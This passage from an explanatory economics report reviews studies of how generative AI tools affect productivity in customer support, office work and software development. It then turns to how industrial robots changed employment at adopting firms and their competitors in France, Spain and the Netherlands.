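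Customers were slightly happier with agents who had the assistant, but they came back with the same problem just as often. Ni and colleagues see the higher satisfaction as a real benefit that a count of solved problems would miss. Among the 20% of agents whom customers had rated highest before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once, and these top-rated agents spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

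Later that year Alibaba tested software that talks to the customer itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 human agents in August 2024. For 302 of them, the software handled the standardised chats, which made up less than a tenth of the total, while the agent supervised and stepped in when it failed. Chats got shorter, but customers gave the standardised ones clearly lower ratings. The other chats went better than before because agents could give them more attention. A task-by-task calculation would count no gain from those chats, since AI had no part in them. Across all chats, Wang and colleagues found that service was faster and of about the same quality.

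Alibaba gave the tool to all its agents the day after each trial ended. The comparison group lasted four weeks in the earlier trial and 17 days in the later one, which is too short to show what agents learn or forget over a year.

### Office work when few colleagues have the tool

Unlike support agents, who work largely alone, most office workers work with others. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees for the trial, and half of them, chosen at random, received a licence for six months. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The team measured behaviour from the programs' activity logs, which record how long people spend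 on email but not what they write.

The largest change was in email, which took the average participant 11.7 hours a week before the trial. Among everyone given a licence, including those who ignored the tool, this fell by an average of 1.3 hours. People who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, cut it by 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they were doing the same work in less time. They also gained four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes.

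Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. People may hold more discussions once software can summarise them, which would use up any time the summaries save. Dillon and colleagues lean towards another explanation. An employee can reorganise an inbox alone, but shortening a weekly meeting needs the agreement of everyone in it, and few of them had Copilot.

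Other habits fit that explanation. People with a licence were slightly more likely to arrive late at a meeting or leave early, which they could do without anyone's permission. They did not become the main author of more documents, which usually requires colleagues to hand work over. But they finished documents with several contributors sooner, by about 25% among regular users, perhaps because Copilot helped them keep up with other people's edits.

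Each firm could buy at most 300 licences, and the median participant had just one close colleague with one. Dillon and colleagues found that people with more licensed colleagues did not change their habits significantly more than others. But even in the half of the sample with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average. The trial therefore measures *b*, the effect of having the tool oneself, in offices where few others have it. That effect could grow if a whole department had the tool and could rearrange its meetings, or shrink if everyone drafted emails in seconds and inboxes filled up.

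Colleagues don't automatically gain from changing their habits together. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Some worked in pairs and had to follow a set procedure for using it together. They produced substantially fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who used the tool as they liked. This is weak evidence about the long run, because a procedure that researchers impose for one session is very different from habits that a department works out over a year. It does suggest that the adjustment lowers productivity at first.

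Use also varied widely among the 66 firms, all of which had been keen enough to volunteer. People with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. Their firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier work habits did.

### From a faster task to more output

All of these trials except the one on working in pairs provide good evidence that the tool made the people studied faster at particular tasks. How much this could add to an economy depends partly on how much of the week such tasks fill. If a marketer spends four hours of a 40-hour week on texts like those in Noy and Zhang's experiment, a 40% saving comes to 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. Dillon and colleagues logged people's whole email load and found an average saving of 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week.

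The effect of AI also depends on who has the tool. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, ran an online experiment outside any firm, in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a business problem with or without AI. Without AI, better-educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). With AI, the gap was 0.14. Less-educated people therefore gain most when researchers assign the tool at random. Outside experiments, many people don't use it. Suh and Oh found that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for work. If the non-users are mainly less-educated people, the average gain in an experiment would overstate the gain across the actual workforce.

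Every tool in the writing, email and support trials is at least two years old, and the models on sale in December 2026 can do much more of this work unaided, so the savings on the same tasks are probably larger now. That makes it more important to know what happens to the saved time, but the trials provide little evidence about this. Dillon and colleagues could see when people saved time, and nearly a quarter of the reduction in email time came outside regular working hours. This gain in employees' free time would probably not be counted in official statistics.

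At the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that agents could handle the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours. If the company cuts those hours, it provides the same service at a lower cost, and any extra output has to come from the agents' next jobs. If it keeps everyone and answers faster, customers save waiting time, which output statistics mostly leave out. Shorter waits may also bring back customers who had given up asking for help, and the company could then need more agents than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not observe staffing or wages, so they cannot tell which of these happened.

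The effect on national statistics also depends on the country. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States. If the company buys fewer hours from the Philippines, Americans gain through cheaper support, but output per hour among American support agents need not change.

None of these researchers tracked competitors or prices, so they could not tell whether faster support won customers from other software companies or whether the small businesses that use the software paid less for it. The agents' 15% gain in problems solved per hour would be the same in any of these cases.

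## Trials in software development

Researchers can trace time savings further in software development than in customer support, because programmers' tools record each step from writing code to releasing a finished program. The measured effect of AI depends heavily on which steps researchers count. It also depends on which programmers agree to take part.

The 56% speed-up on a coding exercise comes from an experiment by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The programmers all wrote the server from scratch, whereas programmers in a job mostly change existing code and spend part of the week in meetings or checking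 colleagues' work.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, tested the same kind of tool on ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers in three experiments covering 4,867 people. The researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before they go into the product. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more of them. Output varies so much between programmers that, even with thousands of participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

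### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers listed a total of 246 tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

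Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing the tasks they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence. The AI lacked much of the developers' knowledge of their projects. They accepted less than half of the code it wrote and spent time prompting it, waiting for it and checking its work.

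The METR uplift study tested 16 developers, too few to settle whether AI slows such developers down. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates a 66% to 79% probability that it does. If the effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, a repeat of the study could find anything from a 55% reduction in task time to a near tripling.

### When the keenest users stay away

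METR began a second trial in August 2025 but decided six months later that it could not rely on the result, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so both estimates are compatible with no effect.

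METR (2026) considers these figures a probable lower bound on the effect for these developers. Participants had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, so some of the keenest users declined to join. Participants also chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50% of them said they had held some back because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

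Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but does not help with the other six. AI would save four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers seven tasks and finds a saving of one hour in 14, or 7%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen the tasks.

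METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less compensation for giving up AI. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any single task had taken.

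In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The time saving was 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD got a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favourable ones in the sample. That figure depends almost entirely on those assumptions, since nobody observed the missing tasks.

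A lower bound on these developers' gains from AI is not a lower bound for programmers in general. Those who refused to work without AI are probably its heaviest users, and the economy also has programmers who seldom use it. Excluding the heaviest users understates the total gain, but applying their gains to everyone would overstate it.

METR has since looked for other ways to measure the effect. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts that the true increase is so large. METR also distinguishes AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. For example, a programmer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. AI makes that task ten times faster, but without it the programmer might never have made the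 chart, because it was not worth ten hours. The chart's value to the employer could then be anything up to ten hours' work, so the time saved does not measure it.

### What the comparison group already uses

By 2026 many programmers without the newest AI tool still had an older one, so trials often measured the effect of moving from one AI tool to another. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of agents that edit files and run programs on a developer's typed instructions. Microsoft's engineers had already had other versions of Copilot for years. Those who began using the agents in the first full week of January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than the researchers forecast they would have without them (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

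Microsoft sells such tools and employed all three researchers. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues based their forecast on those who never adopted them. As a check, they tested for an effect as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found none, so the adopters had probably not been pulling ahead already. The check does not rule out that some engineers started in January because they had a busy project coming. The non-adopters worked at the same company, and some of them may have had to review the adopters' extra pull requests. If that left them less time for their own work, the forecast was too low and the 24% estimate is too high.

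In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 36% after open-source projects adopted agents, if agents were the first AI tool to leave a trace in the project's files. Where developers already used code editors with AI built in, commits rose by only 3%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The Microsoft engineers had also used AI tools before but gained much more, perhaps because their agents were newer. The open-source estimate is also weaker because it comes from only 117 projects and 73 comparison projects.

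In both groups of projects, the code became about 39% more complex, by a standard measure of how hard code is to follow. Changing that code later will take more time, and the person who does it may not be the one who saved time by using the agent. A trial that counts pull requests for four months does not measure this extra time.

### From lines of code to released software

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. It combines GitHub's public records with Microsoft's private data on who used which tools. It counts output at six stages, each built from the one before: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, which are the packaged versions that users can install.

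The researchers compared three generations of AI coding tools. The original Copilot, an autocomplete tool, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request.

Developers were not randomly assigned these tools, so Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over the 11 weeks before the date. The estimated effect is the adopter's figure minus the earlier developer's in later weeks.

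They chose developers from 2024 as the comparison group because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. This also prevents spillovers from distorting the comparison, since an adopter in 2025 cannot take work from, or pass tips to, someone in 2024. But anything else that raised all developers' output in those months of 2025, and not in the same months of 2024, counts as an effect of the tool.

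Developers may also try a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two tools without AI. Commits jumped when people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but the effect soon faded to roughly nothing. Commits rose by a lasting 23% when people adopted Docker, which packages software to run on any machine. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods can explain only a small part of that increase. The table gives the estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

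| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |
| Sum (before rounding) | +1,628% | +290% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

Summaries of the study quote different figures because some add up the effects of all three generations and others cover interactive agents alone. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, gives combined increases of 180% for coding activity, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Other accounts cite the results for interactive agents, which are 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The combined figure for releases includes only two generations, because autonomous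 agents cannot release software themselves and Demirer and colleagues did not estimate any indirect effect.

The sums are rough because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The figure for releases is also less certain than the one for commits, because it covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption and because it differs by tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

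These percentages are averages over people, but an economy-wide estimate depends on the change in the total. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. In the GitHub data, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who make most of the commits. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with the average of 109%.

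### Weak links

Suppose a team has one engineer who can check 10 pull requests a week. If AI lets the programmers write 20, the team still releases 10. Economists call a step like checking a weak link because AI does not speed it up, so it limits total output. They apply the same idea to whole economies. Demirer and colleagues argue that human work on checking, combining and releasing code explains why the gains from AI shrink from one stage to the next.

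The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and so how tightly a weak link limits output. At zero, the inputs must come in fixed proportions, like one driver per taxi. Above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor replacement for checking.

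In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output and 0.25 is the weight on human effort. The exponent comes from the elasticity, which also happens to be 0.25: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a 54% rise in files under the formula. Putting that result back in gives the rise in commits, and so on up to releases. The last column replaces 3.28 with an unlimited amount of code.

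| Stage | Model's prediction for autocomplete | Measured | Model's limit with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +59% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% |

In this model, a tool that only writes code can raise releases by about 9% at most, and the autocomplete of 2022 had already achieved nearly all of that gain. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, and Demirer and colleagues think they did better because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Autonomous agents submit pull requests themselves, which fits their unusually large effect at that stage.

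The good fit is weak evidence for the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two numbers to match these same five measurements. They also assume that both numbers are the same at every stage and that people do not move effort between stages. But a programmer who writes code faster can spend the saved hours on reviewing, which would raise the limit. The formula is more useful for showing how a very large gain at one stage can become a small one at the end.

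Part of the shrinkage may arise simply because AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the count of lines. Demirer and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the fall from commits to releases, and that autocomplete shows the same pattern even though the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Programmers may also use AI for small experiments they never meant to release. Those extra commits would have some value to them, but no reviewer would be holding back a product.

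### More apps and no more users

Software releases do not measure sales, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps and their users in online stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. After years of decline, the number in Google's store rose from about 42,000 a month to 60,000. The number of Chrome browser extensions also grew, but the number of new programs hardly changed on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

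The number of new apps grew, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were about level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome, as they had before. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. A developer who uses AI to publish a second app may well gain users, and a comparison with other developers would show that gain. If total use stays the same, this is business stealing, because those users come from other new apps.

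Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people do not find them. They conclude that buyers have gained little, which goes somewhat beyond their data. Apple's store shows ratings but not downloads, and an app that someone builds for their own family may be useful without getting any ratings. The stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses. Writing such software faster could lower costs without adding an app to any store.

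### Coding ability in late 2026

The coding tools in these trials are out of date too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, during METR's first trial. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months, it has grown nearly sevenfold since December 2025, when the last developers in the GitHub study adopted their tools.

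A model with a ten-hour time horizon would not necessarily save a programmer ten hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a recent hire. The developers in the 2025 trial knew their code well and needed less time. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

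The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to programming today, and the 26% gain at three companies was measured with a tool that is now one of the weaker ones. Newer estimates will be harder to obtain because few programmers are now willing to work without AI. METR has begun to compare one model with another instead. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to speed up the same program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because METR set the task, developers could not withhold tasks from the study, but the pilot did not measure how much either model adds compared with no AI.

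If the weak-link account is right, better code-writing alone will add little to releases, and the effect of newer models will depend on how much of the checking, testing and releasing they take over. The firms that build AI are probably furthest along. METR studied one of them for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

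That evidence comes from one firm, which has early access to its own best models and staff who are expert in using them. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the work between an idea and a finished model still has to wait for a person.

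## Robots: French adopters and their competitors

The trials in writing, support and programming followed workers inside a few firms, so they could not measure effects on competing firms. Economists who study industrial robots can measure these effects, because tax offices hold accounts for nearly every manufacturer in a country, whether or not it bought robots. Industrial robots are programmable machines that do physical work such as welding, painting or assembly, so the size of their effects tells us little about generative AI. But the method of adding up gains and losses across firms is the same for both.

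### Who bought robots

Acemoglu and colleagues studied 55,390 French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015. No single register lists robot buyers, so they combined a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. They found 598 buyers, which made up 1% of the firms but employed 20% of the workers, because large firms buy robots far more often than small ones.

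| Workers in 2010 | Firms | Robot buyers | Buyers' share of firms | Buyers' share of hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 12 | 57% | 78% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 169 | 15% | 21% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 380 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 37 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All | 55,390 | 598 | 1% | 20% |

The list of robot buyers is incomplete. Firms that imported robots from elsewhere in the European Union had to report them only if their total imports of materials and equipment from the EU came to at least €460,000 that year, roughly the price of four or five robots. Some small buyers are therefore probably in the comparison group. If robots helped them grow, the measured gap between buyers and other firms is too small.

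### What changed at the buyers

The researchers compared each buyer's growth over the five years with that of other firms in the same detailed industry and local labour market, allowing for size and value added per worker in 2010. (Value added is a firm's sales minus its spending on materials and other bought-in inputs.) Buyers' value added grew 20% more than other firms', and their hours worked grew 10.9% more. The labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, fell by 4.3 percentage points at the buyers.

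The buyers employed 20% of manufacturing workers, so multiplying their 10.9% employment gain by that share would give a 2.2% rise in manufacturing employment due to robots. This assumes that the other firms would have employed just as many people if nobody had bought a robot.

### Measuring exposure to competitors' robots

To test that assumption, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much of each firm's market belonged to competitors with robots:

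exposure = sum over industries of (share of the firm's sales in that industry) × (share of that industry's sales made by other firms that bought robots)

Suppose a firm makes 70% of its sales in car parts and 30% in furniture fittings. Other firms with robots account for 40% of all sales of car parts and 10% of all sales of furniture fittings. The firm's exposure is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 31%. A firm that sells only car parts has an exposure of 40%.

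The researchers compared only firms with the same main industry. Otherwise, anything else that hurt car-parts makers as a group, such as a slump in car sales, could look like an effect of robots. But within an industry, firms that bought no robots and sell only in that industry all have the same exposure to competitors' robots, so the estimate depends on firms that sell in several industries. The estimate could be wrong if industries with many robots were shrinking for another reason, such as cheap imports. Firms with a sideline in those industries would shrink too, and the researchers would wrongly attribute this to competitors' robots.

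### Adding up gains and losses

With firms weighted by their hours worked, buying robots went with 3.5% more employment growth, and a 10-point rise in exposure to competitors' robots went with 2.5% less. In the notation of the earlier equation, *b* is 0.035 and *c* is −0.250. The sum for manufacturing as a whole is then:

- gains at the buyers: 0.035 × 20% = +0.7%
- losses from competitors' robots: −0.250 × 15.6% = −3.9%
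- total: −3.2%

The second line uses 15.6% because a firm does not compete with itself. If one firm made all the sales in an industry and bought robots, the whole industry would have adopted them, but no firm would have lost customers to a competitor with robots. Large buyers in France had sizeable shares of their own markets, so average exposure to competitors with robots was lower than the buyers' 20% share of workers.

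The 15.6% exposure figure is also based on the assumption that all firms have the same sales per worker. Without it, exposure is 19.3% and the total loss is 4.1%. The result is more sensitive to how narrowly the researchers define a firm's peers. When they compared firms within broad industry groups instead of detailed industries, *c* shrank to −0.110 and the total loss was 1.2% with exposure at 19.3%. It would be 0.8% with exposure at 15.6%.

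Sampling error makes the −3.2% more doubtful. If the errors in *b* and *c* are independent, its margin of error runs from a loss of 6.6% to a gain of 0.2%. As a cross-check, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 240 industries. Employment fell 2.6% more in industries where robot buyers had a 20-percentage-point larger share of the workforce, or 1.4% more when the comparison was within broad industry groups. They call this decline robust, and every version of the estimate has the same sign, but none is precise enough to rule out no effect. A loss of jobs in French manufacturing is therefore likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

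### Counting firms or counting jobs

An unweighted estimate gives a bakery with eight workers the same weight as a carmaker with 8,000. It measures the effect on the average firm, but the effect on total employment depends more on large employers, just as total commits in the GitHub data depended mostly on the most active programmers.

In France, weighting the estimates by employment changes the sign of the total. With the unweighted estimates (0.106 for a firm's own robots and −0.105 for its competitors'), the same sum gives an employment gain of about 0.5% instead of a 3.2% loss. Small firms that bought robots grew a lot in percentage terms but employed few people. Large firms grew less, and the losses from competition were larger where most of the workers were.

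| Change at robot buyers relative to other firms | Every firm counts equally | Firms count by hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +20.4% | +9.4% |
| Hours worked | +10.9% | +5.4% |
| Value added per hour | +9.5% | +4.0% (could be zero) |
| Revenue TFP | +2.4% | −1.1% (could be zero) |
| Average hourly wage | +0.9% | −0.8% (could be zero) |
| Labour share | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |

The 5.4% in this table falls to the 3.5% used in the sum once the researchers account for exposure to competitors' robots. A large buyer probably faces less competition from robots than its peers do because it owns many of its industry's robots. The simpler comparison includes that advantage in the estimated effect of the buyer's own robots.

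Weighting lets a few very large firms drive the result, so an unrelated success or failure at one of them can move the estimate. Weighting also more than doubles the margin of error on the competitors' effect.

The average firm's labour share is also a poor guide to that of the whole sector. Between 2010 and 2015, the average French manufacturer's labour share rose by 2.4 percentage points, but that of manufacturing as a whole fell by 0.9 points. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the difference to robot buyers, which were large and paid workers a shrinking share of their value added.

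### Output and productivity

In the French study, employment rises at firms that adopt robots but falls across the industry. This does not establish that robots are bad for the economy, because the effect on value added is less certain. The estimate for competitors is −0.209 with a standard error of 0.159, so the effect could well be zero. The same calculation as before gives a 1.7% fall in the industry's value added, with a margin from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 3%, so it cannot show whether French industry produced more or less because of robots. If the industry totals for hours and value added were exactly right, hours would have fallen more than value added, and output per hour would have risen by about 1.5%.

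The productivity gain at the firms that bought robots is uncertain too. Their revenue TFP rose by 2.4% in the unweighted comparison, but the gain disappears when large firms count for more. That could mean that robots made large firms no more efficient, or that those firms passed their savings on to customers.

Export prices give some support to the second explanation. Among 6,614 exporters, robot buyers' export prices fell 5.7% relative to other firms' when firms are weighted by hours. If the buyers had cut all their prices by that much, a 1.1% fall in revenue TFP would imply that physical output per unit of input rose about 4.6%. That is a rough guess, since the price data cover only exporters and the unweighted price cut is less than 1%. But lower prices benefit customers, and neither employment nor revenue TFP includes that benefit.

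### Why buyers can hire while the industry shrinks

The appendix to the French study contains a model in which a robot can do some of a firm's tasks more cheaply than a worker. It uses four quantities:

- π is the logarithm of labour's cost relative to a robot's on the same task
- θ is the share of tasks already automated
- σ measures how readily customers switch between firms
- ε measures how easily the supply of robots and other capital expands

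A firm that automates increases its employment relative to its competitors if π is above 1 ÷ ((σ − 1)(1 − θ)). Total employment falls if π is below 1 ÷ ((1 + ε)(1 − θ)). For illustration, if σ is 6, θ is 0.3 and ε is 1, the two thresholds are 0.29 and 0.71. Automating firms then gain employment relative to their competitors once labour costs 33% more than a robot for the same task, but total employment rises only once labour costs about twice as much as a robot.

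The thresholds differ because a small price cut is enough to attract a competitor's customers, whereas total output has to grow a lot to make up for the tasks that workers have lost. When the saving from automation falls between the two thresholds, automating firms add workers relative to their competitors while total employment shrinks. Finding that robot buyers hire more than other firms shows only that the saving is above the lower threshold, not whether it is above the upper one. The model also has a term that is the same for all firms, which cancels out of any comparison between firms, just as *a* does in the earlier equation.

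### Limits of the French estimate

The French figures are correlations. Firms chose whether to buy robots, and those that expected to grow had more reason to do so. Controlling for a firm's sales rank, machinery and share of production workers cut the unweighted gain in hours from 10.9% to 8.9%. None of these controls measures how fast a firm was already growing before 2010, so some of the remaining gain may be growth that would have happened anyway.

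The sample includes only firms that were active throughout the five years. If competition from robot buyers drove a firm out of business, the sum leaves out the jobs lost there. It also leaves out jobs at firms that started after 2010. Five years may also be too short for workers and customers to adjust.

The sum also leaves out effects on other industries. If robots make machinery cheaper, the farms and builders that buy machinery may expand and hire. Acemoglu and colleagues state that their method cannot capture this, so the −3.2% covers French manufacturing, not the whole economy. Economists have also found job losses in US local labour markets, but others who measured French automation differently found that it created jobs.

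### Spanish firms over 27 years

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) covers a longer period, 1990 to 2016, using an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers. Every four years, firms in the survey report whether they use robots, so adoption does not have to be inferred from purchases.

The better firms adopted robots first. An earlier version of the study, *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019), reported that a firm whose output was one standard deviation higher when it joined the survey was 8 percentage points more likely to adopt robots later. Exporters were also more likely to adopt, while firms with many university graduates were less likely to adopt than others with similar output.

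Raw comparisons are misleading because firms that adopt robots often had advantages beforehand. In a group of almost 100 firms, those that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while those that never adopted had over 20% fewer. To separate the robots' effect from these earlier advantages, Koch and colleagues estimated each firm's probability of adopting from its sales, growth, exports and other traits in the year before. They then gave more weight to firms whose choice was unlikely, so an adopter with a 20% chance of adopting counts five times, as does a non-adopter with an 80% chance. This makes the two groups similar on the traits the survey measures. With these weights, they estimated that adopting robots raised output by almost 25% and employment by around 10% within four years.

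They checked whether firms that would adopt robots four years later were already producing more. They concluded that their adjustments had dealt with the problem, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate hardly changed, from 7.3% without any adjustment to 7.5% with the reweighting, and it lost significance only because its margin of error grew. Some of the 25% may therefore be an advantage the adopters already had.

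Koch and colleagues estimate that when firms with robots account for half of an industry's sales, the other firms lose about 10% of their jobs, and a larger share of their output, compared with an industry that has no robots. They also found weak evidence that more of these firms close, which supports the concern that the French sample misses some losses.

In the simplest version of the estimates, a non-adopter at that halfway point has about 8% fewer jobs than it would have in a robot-free industry, and an adopter has about 1% more. Nearly all of the 9-point gap between them is the non-adopter's loss, though a comparison of the two firms would make it look like a gain from robots. The adopter's 1% gain has a wide margin of error, so the true figure could be larger or negative.

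In a second test, Koch and colleagues used the number of robots in each industry instead of the share of sales at firms with robots. They describe the results as similar, but the estimated losses at non-adopters became too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The Spanish productivity results depend heavily on method. In the 2019 version, Koch and colleagues estimated that TFP tripled between 1990 and 2016 among firms that stayed in the survey throughout, and that it would only have doubled without robots. They attributed a third of the robots' contribution to workers moving from non-adopters to adopters. The 2020 version uses the same survey but a broader sample and a different method of estimating productivity. It found that manufacturing TFP fell by 25% between 1994 and 2007, and that robots raised TFP by 1% or less in the following year, averaged over all firms. Exporters gained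 about 1.3%, and other firms had no measurable gain. The estimates for jobs and output at the adopters barely changed between versions.

### Dutch competitors and their workers

Competitors of robot adopters also lost jobs in the Netherlands. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses data from 2009 to 2020 and finds that hours worked grew 4.3% more at robot adopters than at comparable firms. When robot adoption among a firm's competitors was one standard deviation higher, the firm's hours fell by 6% and its value added by 4.4%. The loss of value added is clearer here than in France, where the estimate was too imprecise to confirm a loss.

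The Dutch measure of competition is cruder than the French one because the researchers lacked detailed data on what each firm sells. They used robot adopters' share of sales in a firm's main industry. An industry's own troubles could therefore affect both its robot purchases and its employment. To reduce that risk, the researchers used only the part of robot adoption they could predict from the number of robots in the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier.

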